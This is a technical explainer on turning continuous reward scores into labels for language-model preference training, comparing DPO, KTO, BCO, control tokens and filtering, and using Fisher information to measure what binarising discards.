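# Turning continuous reward scores into labels for training: what is lost, and which objectives accept the scores themselves

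## What are reward scores, and how do they steer a language model?

A language model assigns probabilities to the texts that could follow a given text, called the prompt. Developers first train it to predict a large body of writing, and then usually to imitate good answers to questions and instructions. Next, the model learns from feedback on its own responses. People or programs grade the responses, and training raises the probability of responses like those that earned high grades. The grade often begins as a number called a reward score, written $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

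Many training methods cannot use that number directly, so the developer must first replace each score with a label, which may be a category such as "good" or "bad", or a mark on the better of two responses. Replacing scores with a few categories is called discretising, or binarising if there are only two. Labels lose some of the information in the scores. Responses that scored 0.95 and 0.7 can both become "good", and a narrow win gets the same label as a wide one. Researchers call feedback cardinal if it includes magnitudes and ordinal if it gives only an order. How much the loss matters depends partly on where the scores come from and partly on what an ideal training method would do with them.

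### Where scores come from

The most direct source of reward scores is people rating responses on a scale. For the dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators graded responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), employed about 1,000 annotators, whose agreement on helpfulness was still only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.465 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) used a finer scale, a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" whose position was recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that participants never saw. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five labellers stated amounts of money they would be willing to pay, across more than 25,000 combinations of a prompt and two responses. A thumbs-up button gives a much coarser score. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for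 Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) treat a thumbs-up as a score of 1 and point out that ordinary users supply far more of this feedback than paid raters supply comparisons.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often train a second network to imitate it. This reward model usually starts as a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard construction, which adds a final layer that outputs a single number. The resulting model can score any text, even a fragment. In an example from Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, one off-the-shelf reward model gave −0.385 to "I love to walk", 2.305 to "I love to walk the dog", and 1.619 to the longer text with a comma added at the end.

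Developers fit most reward models to comparisons between responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that in such a model only the differences between scores predict preferences. A single score has no probabilistic meaning. A score of 2.3 can be judged good or bad only against the score of another response to the same prompt, so labeling every response above 2 "good" is hard to justify. Some newer reward models learn absolute ratings by regression instead, and the level of a score means more in those models.

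A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge if given instructions and a scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) used another model, Qwen3 32B, to score chat responses between 0 and 1. Scores from such judges tend to bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings clustered near the top of the scale, so ties were frequent. It also collected ten ratings for each response and found that one in five, and often more, differed from that response's most common rating.

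Before a judge outputs a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible grade. Averaging the grades, weighted by these probabilities, gives a finer score than keeping only the most likely grade. Suppose a judge puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 for one response, and 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3 for another. The most likely grade is 4 both times, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that keeping only the most likely grade can erase such differences, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that continuous scores such as the average are more accurate in practice. Giving the judge a longer scale is less certain to help. The same study sharply reduced ties by moving from 9 possible grades to 99, but *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, reports the best agreement with humans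 on the 0–5 scale.

Sometimes a program can measure the outcome, so no judge is needed. For code, the *Olmo 3* developers ran each response against a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether the code does what it should). They tried two scores: the share of tests passed, and 1 if every test passed or 0 otherwise. For mathematics, they compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 if the two matched and 0 if they didn't. Rubrics fall between measurement and judgement. In the version that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies, a judge marks each of several weighted criteria as met or not met.

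Of these sources, the reward model most clearly produces a naturally continuous score. Slider ratings, money amounts and a judge's averaged grades are nearly continuous. The share of tests passed moves in steps, since ten tests allow only eleven values. Ratings from 0 to 4 are already ordered categories. A thumbs-up or an exact-match check in mathematics is already binary, so it doesn't need to be discretised.

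### What an ideal method would do with them

Given scores, the obvious plan is to train the model to produce responses with the highest average score. The trouble is that a reward model is reliable only on texts resembling those it learned from, and a language model in pursuit of score alone will drift away from them. It may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues give both dangers as reasons for the standard remedy, which is a charge for moving away from the starting point. Call the model in training the policy, $\pi$, and the fixed model it starts from the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is then

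$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Training maximises the average score of the policy's own responses, minus β times the policy's distance from the reference policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number β sets how heavily the distance counts, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

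This problem has an exact solution, known well before its use in language models:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy, $\pi^*$, assigns each response its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by an exponential of the score and divided by the partition function $Z(x)$, the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this in two lines. For any policy $\pi$ and a given prompt, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

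To illustrate the formula, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.25, their scores are 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, and β is 0.2. Later sections also use this example.

| Response | Score $r$ | Reference probability | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.25 | 20.1 | 0.117 |
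| C | 0.7 | 0.25 | 33.1 | 0.193 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.25 | 115.6 | 0.674 |

Here $Z$ is about 42.9. The optimal policy raises the average score from 0.61 to 0.85 and incurs a penalty of 0.10, for a net value of 0.75. Always answering with D would get the top score of 0.95, but the penalty would be 0.28 and the net value only 0.67.

The optimal policy depends on the sizes of the scores, not just their order. If C scored 0.8 instead of 0.7, the ranking would stay the same, but C's optimal probability would rise from 19% to 28% and D's would fall from 67% to 60%. The policy also depends on β, giving D only 34% at β = 1 but 99% at β = 0.05. Adding 10 to all four scores changes nothing, because it multiplies every numerator and $Z$ by the same factor, which cancels. The formula depends on score gaps between responses to the same prompt, measured in units of β.

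*Olmo 3* omits the KL penalty from its reinforcement learning stage, describes this as common practice, and reports no instability or over-optimisation as a result. Methods that learn from a fixed set of responses still start from the formula.

### The sum that nobody can compute

There are two broad ways to move a policy towards $\pi^*$, online and offline training. In online training, the policy generates fresh responses, a reward model or a test suite scores them, and each update makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used online algorithm, needs no partition function because it works directly with the scores of the sampled responses. In offline training, the policy learns from responses collected beforehand, perhaps from another model or from user logs, and generates none itself. This is simpler and takes less compute. It also suggests a different strategy, which is to fit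 the policy to the formula for $\pi^*$, since the formula gives the right probability for every response.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the equation to fit:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right, β times the log of the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that the optimal policy makes more likely than the reference policy does, and negative for those it makes less likely. Everything in the equation is easy to compute except $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need its own score.

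$Z(x)$ is hard to estimate by sampling. It is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses from the reference policy, and the exponential gives enormous weight to rare, very high scores. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples when scores follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1. The responses that dominate the average score around ten standard deviations above the mean, so no realistic sample will contain one.

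Without $Z(x)$, a response's score alone is not enough to tell whether to raise or lower its probability. In the example, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.752, so response C, with a score of 0.7, has an implicit reward of 0.7 − 0.752 = −0.052. The optimal policy therefore makes C less likely than before, even though its score is above the average of the four.

With two responses to the same prompt the difficulty goes away. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, so subtracting one response's equation from the other's removes it:

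$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y_1|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)\big]-\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y_2|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)\big].$$

For D and C, the left side is 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.198 + 0.052 = 0.25. $Z$ cancels, so its value isn't needed. This cancellation is the main reason offline methods came to work on pairs. Pairing preserves the score gap between the two responses, which is the left side of the equation. The size of that gap is lost only if the developer then replaces it with a record of which response won.

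### From score gaps to preferences, and to DPO

Pairs were also attractive because people find them easy to judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but may confidently pick the better of two. Comparing responses can require more judgements than scoring them, though. According to *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), scoring $K$ responses takes $K$ judgements, while comparing every pair takes $K(K-1)/2$. For ten responses, that is 10 judgements against 45.

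To learn from comparisons one needs a rule connecting them to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. It makes the chance of preferring one response a function of the score gap:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero between two scores gives 50%, and a large gap gives nearly 100%. In the example, raters who followed the model would prefer D to C 56% of the time and D to A 68% of the time. If all the scores were multiplied by ten, they would prefer D to C 92% of the time. The model therefore requires scores on a particular scale, and there is no particular reason to expect a share of tests passed to be on that scale. The model is also only an approximation of how people choose. It implies that human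 valuations follow a logistic distribution, but the money amounts in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* were more peaked, with thinner tails.

Rafailov and colleagues combined this rule with the cancellation above to obtain direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The input is a set of preference pairs, each with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The derivation is short. Start from Bradley–Terry, replace the score gap with the difference in implicit rewards, put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and maximise the likelihood of the recorded preferences:

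$$\begin{aligned}
p(y_w\succ y_l\,|\,x)&=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\\
&=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)&=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big]
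\end{aligned}$$

Minimising this loss requires only the two models' probabilities for two texts, with no separate reward model, sampling during training or partition function. This simplicity made DPO very popular.

The score $r$ appears in the first line but not in the last, where the subscript $w$ records only which response was preferred. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the pairs "D over C" and "D over A" each contribute a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, although their score gaps are 0.25 and 0.75. Human comparisons lose nothing here, because the raters never gave a magnitude, but someone who has scores and ranks the responses in order to use DPO discards the size of each gap.

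### What training on fixed responses costs

Offline and online training are the ends of a range. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the training responses. One update per refresh is fully online, never refreshing is offline, and they called the settings in between semi-online. Offline DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 47.4% to 53.7%, while every semi-online and online variant reached between 57% and 59%. The gap was much wider on open-ended instructions. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a baseline model, offline DPO reached a win rate of 53.2% and online DPO reached 83.1%.

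The instruction experiment compares scores and labels directly, because the same reward model supplied the feedback throughout. GRPO used the raw scores, while DPO used them only to label the highest-scoring response to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. GRPO, which trained online, reached 75.2%, well above offline DPO but below online DPO. In this experiment, GRPO's advantage over offline DPO came from training on fresh responses, so anyone comparing only those two methods would have wrongly attributed it to the raw scores.

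## How do scores become labels, and which methods require it?

A developer can turn scores into labels in several ways. One is to keep the best and worst responses to each prompt, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for DPO. A developer can also compare each score with a threshold, write a category into the training text, or discard the low-scoring responses and train the model to imitate the rest. The table applies these conversions to the four example responses.

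| Conversion | A (0.2) | B (0.6) | C (0.7) | D (0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair the best with the worst | rejected | unused | unused | chosen |
| Pair the best with a random other (here C) | unused | unused | rejected | chosen |
| Threshold at 0.5 | bad | good | good | good |
| Threshold at 0.65 | bad | bad | good | good |
| Grades from 0 to 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Keep only scores above 0.65 | dropped | dropped | kept | kept |

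### Pairing

DPO needs one chosen and one rejected response, so a developer with four scored responses must pick two. The best-known case is UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* entry, GPT-4 rated responses from 17 models on a scale of 1 to 5. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned these ratings into preference pairs to train a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They averaged each response's ratings over criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, marked the response with the highest average as chosen, and drew one of the other three at random as rejected. They used a random response instead of the worst one to make the pairs more varied and the DPO objective harder.

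In the example, D is always the chosen response, and the rejected one is A, B or C with equal probability. The score gap is 0.75, 0.35 or 0.25, but the pair records only that D scored higher. Pairing requires no threshold because it compares the two responses with each other, so the score needed to be chosen varies from prompt to prompt. If another prompt's responses scored 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, the last would be chosen despite scoring no better than A.

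Tied scores need their own rule, and Tunstall and colleagues describe theirs in two slightly different ways. In one place they say they draw the rejected response from those with lower scores, and in another from "the remaining three". If C had also scored 0.95, tying with D, the first rule would reject A or B. Under the second, a third of the draws would pair C with D, and DPO would train the model to prefer one of two equally rated responses. If all four tied, the first rule would give no pair and the second would give an arbitrary one. Judges' ratings often bunch near the top of the scale, so the choice of rule could affect many prompts.

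Two of the four responses go unused, or about 128,000 rated responses over the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues tried to use them by training DPO on more pairs. A model trained on the best response paired with each of the other three won 58.1% of comparisons with the single-pair model, but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark graded by GPT-4 (7.22 against 7.34). Training on all six possible pairs gave a win rate of 48.1%. It is therefore doubtful that the extra pairs helped DPO, at least in this simple form.

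Averaging the ratings loses information before any responses are paired, since a response rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 on four criteria has the same average as one rated 4 on all of them. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that the binarised UltraFeedback labels combine helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following into one label, which amounts to a choice of values whenever helpfulness conflicts with safety. The converted data was still useful for training. Chen and colleagues list the model's MT-Bench score as 6.45 before DPO and 7.34 after it.

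### Thresholding

Pairing requires at least two responses to the same prompt, and a company that logs its users' reactions usually has only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which trains on single responses, each labeled "desirable" or "undesirable". To get these labels from scores, a developer picks a threshold and calls every response above it desirable.

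Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 changes B's label, so training lowers B's probability instead of raising it, even though its score is still 0.6. At 0.65, B and C get opposite labels with scores only 0.1 apart, while C and D share a label despite a gap of 0.25. Neither threshold matches the optimal policy's dividing line, $\beta\log Z(x)$, which varies by prompt. Here it is 0.752, above every score but D's.

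To write the loss, let $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ stand for the implicit reward, computed with the policy in training. Each response then contributes

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-z)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(z-\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}\qquad z=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

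KTO's design comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the reference point is $z$, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. If the model raises the probability of a desirable response through a crude change that also shifts everything else it writes, $z$ rises along with $\hat r_\theta$ and the loss barely falls, so the model has to learn what is specific to the desirable responses. Computing $z$ exactly would require slow sampling, so KTO estimates it by matching each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt and averaging the log ratios.

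The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses, so they should be adjusted when the threshold changes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable responses 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. At a threshold of 0.65, the example has two of each, so equal weights are enough. At 0.9, it has one desirable response and three undesirable ones, so $\lambda_D$ should be 3 to 4.5 times $\lambda_U$.

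Ethayarajh and colleagues made labels from preference pairs by marking each chosen response as desirable and each rejected one as undesirable, an assumption they called naive. Under this rule, C is undesirable if it was paired with D, although it would be desirable at a threshold of 0.65. For scored data, they suggested using a threshold and giving extreme scores more weight. They did not specify the weights, but distance from the threshold is a natural choice. At 0.65, A would have a weight of 0.45, D 0.30, and B and C only 0.05 each. This would keep some of the magnitude that the label discards, and B's change of label would matter much less.

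Binary Classifier Optimization, or BCO, takes the same labels but uses a different loss. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the language model as a classifier that predicts whether a response is desirable. The higher the implicit reward, the higher the predicted probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{desirable}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{undesirable}}\big[w(x)\,\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big].$$

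The shift $\delta$ lies halfway between the average implicit reward of the desirable responses and that of the undesirable ones. The factor $w(x)$ reweights prompts because of the thresholding.

Jung and colleagues justify the loss by relating it to DPO. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})=1+e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-a}+e^{-b}\;>\;1+e^{-(a+b)}.$$

For any real $a$ and $b$, $-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(b)>-\log\sigma(a+b)$. Setting $a=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\delta$ and $b=\delta-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ makes the left side the classifier's loss on a chosen and a rejected response. The right side becomes the DPO loss because $\delta$ cancels. The classifier's loss is therefore an upper bound on the DPO loss, and training the classifier lowers that bound. For fixed rewards, the gap between the two losses grows with $e^{-a}+e^{-b}$, which is smallest when $\delta$ is midway between the two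 implicit rewards.

The argument assumes that the desirable and undesirable responses answer the same prompts, and a threshold can easily break this assumption. To imitate user feedback, Jung and colleagues converted UltraFeedback's helpfulness ratings to labels, counting a 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so a 4 got the same label as a 1. For responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the labels were balanced on chat prompts, but question-answering prompts produced few thumbs-ups, so the threshold separated the prompts as well as the responses. To correct for this, BCO estimates the odds of a thumbs-up from the prompt alone and uses them as $w(x)$, which gives more weight to undesirable responses on the kinds of prompt that usually get a thumbs-up. With a model of 1.6 billion parameters, the plain classifier loss won 12.2% of comparisons against GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses. Adding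 both the shift and the reweighting raised this to 16.2%.

KTO and BCO also differ in how they handle a label that contradicts the model. Suppose a response labeled desirable has an implicit reward 3 below the reference point, and all weights equal 1. The slope of the BCO loss there is 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, so training pushes hard to raise the response's probability. The slope of the KTO loss is only 0.045, against a maximum of 0.25. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this small slope an advantage because such a label may well be wrong, but they concede that KTO can also ignore difficult examples that the model needs to learn.

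### Control tokens

A label can also go into the training text, which leaves the ordinary next-token loss unchanged. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this from the start of training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored every sentence of their training documents, or every line of code, and put a special "good" token before it if the score reached a threshold and a "bad" token if it didn't. The 124-million-parameter model learned to predict the marked text. At generation time, they prompted it with the "good" token.

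They tried three kinds of score. For offensive language, the score was the negative of a classifier's estimated probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal information, it was the negative of the number of detected items per character, and for Python style, the negative of the number of style violations per character. In each case, the label kept only which side of the threshold the score fell on. In the example, with a threshold of 0.65, the model would read A and B after the "bad" token and C and D after the "good" one. It would learn from all four texts, but the tokens would give it no reason to favour D over C. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would also learn what "good" means from B.

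Korbak and colleagues tuned the threshold by training models with different values and choosing according to how undesirable the models' samples were and how far their output distribution was from GPT-3's, a rough check on general ability. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports a further test of how the threshold affects the trade-off between these two measures. A higher threshold means that fewer segments carry the "good" token. The thesis also reports that, in the toxicity and personal-information experiments, Korbak set the probability of both tokens to zero during generation so that the model could not write a "bad" token and then continue with undesirable text.

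The method worked well in pretraining, where the average toxicity of the model's samples fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It was less competitive for fine-tuning larger models on preferences. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared it with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. DPO did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above.

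Quark, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, sorts responses into more than two categories. It samples responses from the model, ranks them by score and divides them into equal-sized groups, or quantiles, each with its own token. After training the model on the responses marked with these tokens, it samples new ones using the top group's token, adds them to the pool and repeats the cycle. The developer chooses only the number of groups, and the scores in the pool determine the thresholds. As the model improves, the thresholds change, so a response that was once in the top group can fall into a lower one.

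SteerLM, which researchers at Nvidia published in 2023, used graded attributes such as helpfulness and humour. A separate model predicted each response's grades, the language model learned to write responses given their grades, and users could then request particular grades in the prompt. A similar helpfulness grade from 0 to 4 can be made in the example by multiplying each score by four and rounding, which gives the four responses grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The grades preserve the order of the responses, but gaps of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.25 between neighbouring scores all become one grade.

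### Filtering

The simplest conversion is to fine-tune on the responses that score above a cut-off and discard the rest. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps B, C and D, and one of 0.65 keeps C and D. The kept responses all count equally, so the model learns to imitate C as much as D. Training doesn't directly lower A's probability, which falls only because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one.

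Korbak and colleagues compared filtering with other pretraining methods. They averaged the scores of a document's sentences and kept the document if the average exceeded a threshold. Averaging can hide a highly toxic sentence, since a document with one such sentence in a hundred has an average toxicity of only about 0.01. They set the threshold at a percentile of the documents' scores, which fixes the share of the data to keep rather than a level of quality. In the example, keeping the top half means keeping C and D, whatever their scores. They repeated the remaining documents until the model had trained on the same number of tokens as with the other methods.

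Filtering gave the best compliance with Python style, slightly ahead of control tokens, but control tokens were more dependable overall. They were the only method that no alternative beat, on any of the three tasks, at both avoiding undesirable text and staying close to GPT-3. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to the text that filtering discards, since a model can learn useful things about language from an offensive document if it also learns not to imitate it.

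### Why developers convert

The most immediate reason to convert scores into labels is that some losses don't take a score as input. DPO's loss distinguishes a winner from a loser, and the KTO and BCO losses distinguish two classes of response. The same is true of the trainers in TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face that Jung and colleagues used for their DPO and KTO runs. Its DPO trainer reads a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and its KTO trainer reads a prompt, a response and a true-or-false label. Neither requires a score. TRL's GRPO trainer, by contrast, calls a function that returns a number, so the need to convert comes from the choice of objective, not the library. Most label-based methods date from 2022 to 2024, but researchers still use them. For example, *MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO with labels on single responses to make reasoning models more factual.

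Even if people compare responses more reliably than they rate them, as is also commonly argued, that is a reason to collect comparisons in the first place, not to convert existing scores. When a script ranks 0.95 above 0.7, nobody makes a new comparison, so the ranking inherits any errors in the scores. Suppose each score in the example has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The script would then wrongly rank B above C 24% of the time, but it would almost never rank A above D. A threshold of 0.65 would mislabel B and C 31% of the time each.

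A better argument for labels is that the developer doesn't have to calibrate a scale. To use score gaps, the developer must decide how many units of β a gap of 0.25 corresponds to, and the answer changes if all the scores are multiplied by ten. Preference pairs stay the same under any change that preserves the order of the scores, but labels set by a threshold may not. Suppose a judge is harsher on this prompt and gives all four responses 0.15 less. The pairs don't change, and neither does the optimal policy, which depends only on score gaps. But B now scores 0.45 and C 0.55, so B becomes undesirable at a threshold of 0.5, and C becomes undesirable at 0.65. A single threshold for all prompts makes sense only if a score means the same thing on each of them, which is doubtful for reward models fitted to comparisons.

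Binary labels are also easy to collect. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO expecting that many approvals and disapprovals would make up for the weaker signal in each one. That is a good reason to use the labels users already supply, but a developer who has scores gains no extra data by binarising them.

### Paired losses against single-response losses

A developer with several scored responses per prompt can form pairs or label each response separately, and early comparisons disagreed about which works better. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though they made KTO's training data by splitting DPO's pairs into single responses. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, switching from DPO to KTO raised one model's accuracy from 40.0% to 53.5%. However, Jung and colleagues found that KTO produced only about half as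 much improvement as DPO on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, comparing eight losses on the same preference pairs. Four of the losses, including DPO, depend on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards or a similar quantity. The other four raise that quantity for the chosen response and lower it for the rejected one separately. For each loss, the researchers started from the same fine-tuned model and ran a separate search over β and the learning rate.

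With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four paired losses won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and the four single-response losses won between 13.5% and 17.3%. None of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four separates the results more widely. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, every paired loss again had a higher win rate than every single-response loss. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the results were mixed, and on an easier summarisation task nearly every loss won over 90% of comparisons.

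Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the difference to how each loss treats pairs that are already in the right order. Suppose the chosen response has an implicit reward of 3 and the rejected one has 1. DPO pushes the first up and the second down with equal force, 0.12 each, which leaves their average unchanged. A plain classifier loss pushes the first up with a force of 0.05 and the second down with a force of 0.73, because the rejected response's reward is still above zero. Most of that push lowers the average reward of responses to this prompt, which does not help order them. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize, with support from small controlled experiments, that this uses up capacity the model could have used on harder pairs. On this account, the gap appears on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones for either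 approach to do better.

These results favour pairing over thresholding for a developer who already has several scores per prompt and a model of 7 billion parameters or more. They apply to offline training, and the eight losses did not include KTO or BCO. BCO's shift, $\delta$, is one number for the whole dataset, so it cannot correct for a general level that differs from prompt to prompt.

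## How much information does a label discard?

Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, quantifies the information that threshold labels and preference pairs discard.

### Cutting a score in two

Suppose a judge's score for a response, $r$, equals the response's true quality, $\theta$, plus a random error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of an observation changes as $\theta$ changes:

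$$I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(\text{observation}\,|\,\theta)\Big)^2\Big].$$

With $n$ independent observations, no unbiased estimate of $\theta$ can have a variance below $1/(nI)$. Halving the information $I$ therefore doubles the number of observations needed for a given precision.

For the score itself, the derivative is $(r-\theta)/s^2$ and the information is $1/s^2$. Now keep only whether the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Any yes-or-no observation with probability $p$ has information $(dp/d\theta)^2/[p(1-p)]$. Write $d=(t-\theta)/s$ for the distance from the true quality to the threshold in standard deviations, $\varphi$ for the normal density and $\Phi$ for its cumulative distribution. The label then keeps this share of the score's information:

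$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\varphi(d)^2}{\Phi(d)\,[1-\Phi(d)]}.$$

At $d=0$ the threshold is at the median of the possible scores. The numerator is $1/(2\pi)$ and the denominator is $1/4$, so the share is $2/\pi$, or about 64%.

| Distance of the threshold from the median | Share kept | Labels worth 100 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 64% | 157 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 172 |
| 1 | 44% | 228 |
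| 1.5 | 27% | 372 |
| 2 | 13% | 763 |

Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, use the same formula to study sensors that can send only one bit per reading. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that no one-bit message about a normal reading can carry more than $2/\pi$ of its information, so a more elaborate binary label would not help. Reaching that limit requires a threshold close to $\theta$, which is unknown. Kipnis and Duchi show that in large samples it is enough to estimate $\theta$ roughly from a first batch and then move the threshold once, to that estimate. If every bit must depend only on its own reading, no scheme reaches the limit for all values of $\theta$.

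A developer who already has the scores may care less about a hidden quality than about how much of the variation between responses the labels preserve. This can be measured by replacing each score with the average of its category and calculating the share of the variance that remains. If the scores are normally distributed, that share is again given by the formula above, with $d$ now measured from the average score. *Lower Bounds for Learning Distributions under Communication Constraints via Fisher Information* (2019) shows that the information in a binned observation can be found by averaging the derivative of the log-likelihood within each bin, squaring the result, and averaging over the bins. For a normal variable, the derivative with respect to the mean is proportional to the distance from the mean, so binning removes the same share of the information as of the variance.

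The variance calculation also works on the four scores in the running example, although they are not normally distributed. A threshold of 0.65 separates A and B (average 0.4) from C and D (average 0.825) and keeps 62% of the variance. A threshold of 0.5 keeps 78%, because A is so far below the rest, and one of 0.9 keeps only 52%. Keeping the most variance doesn't make 0.5 the best threshold for training, because it gives B, C and D the same label, while the optimal policy assigns them probabilities of 12%, 19% and 67%. Variance counts a gap of 0.3 equally anywhere on the scale, but the optimal policy is most sensitive to gaps among the high-scoring responses.

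### What statisticians found

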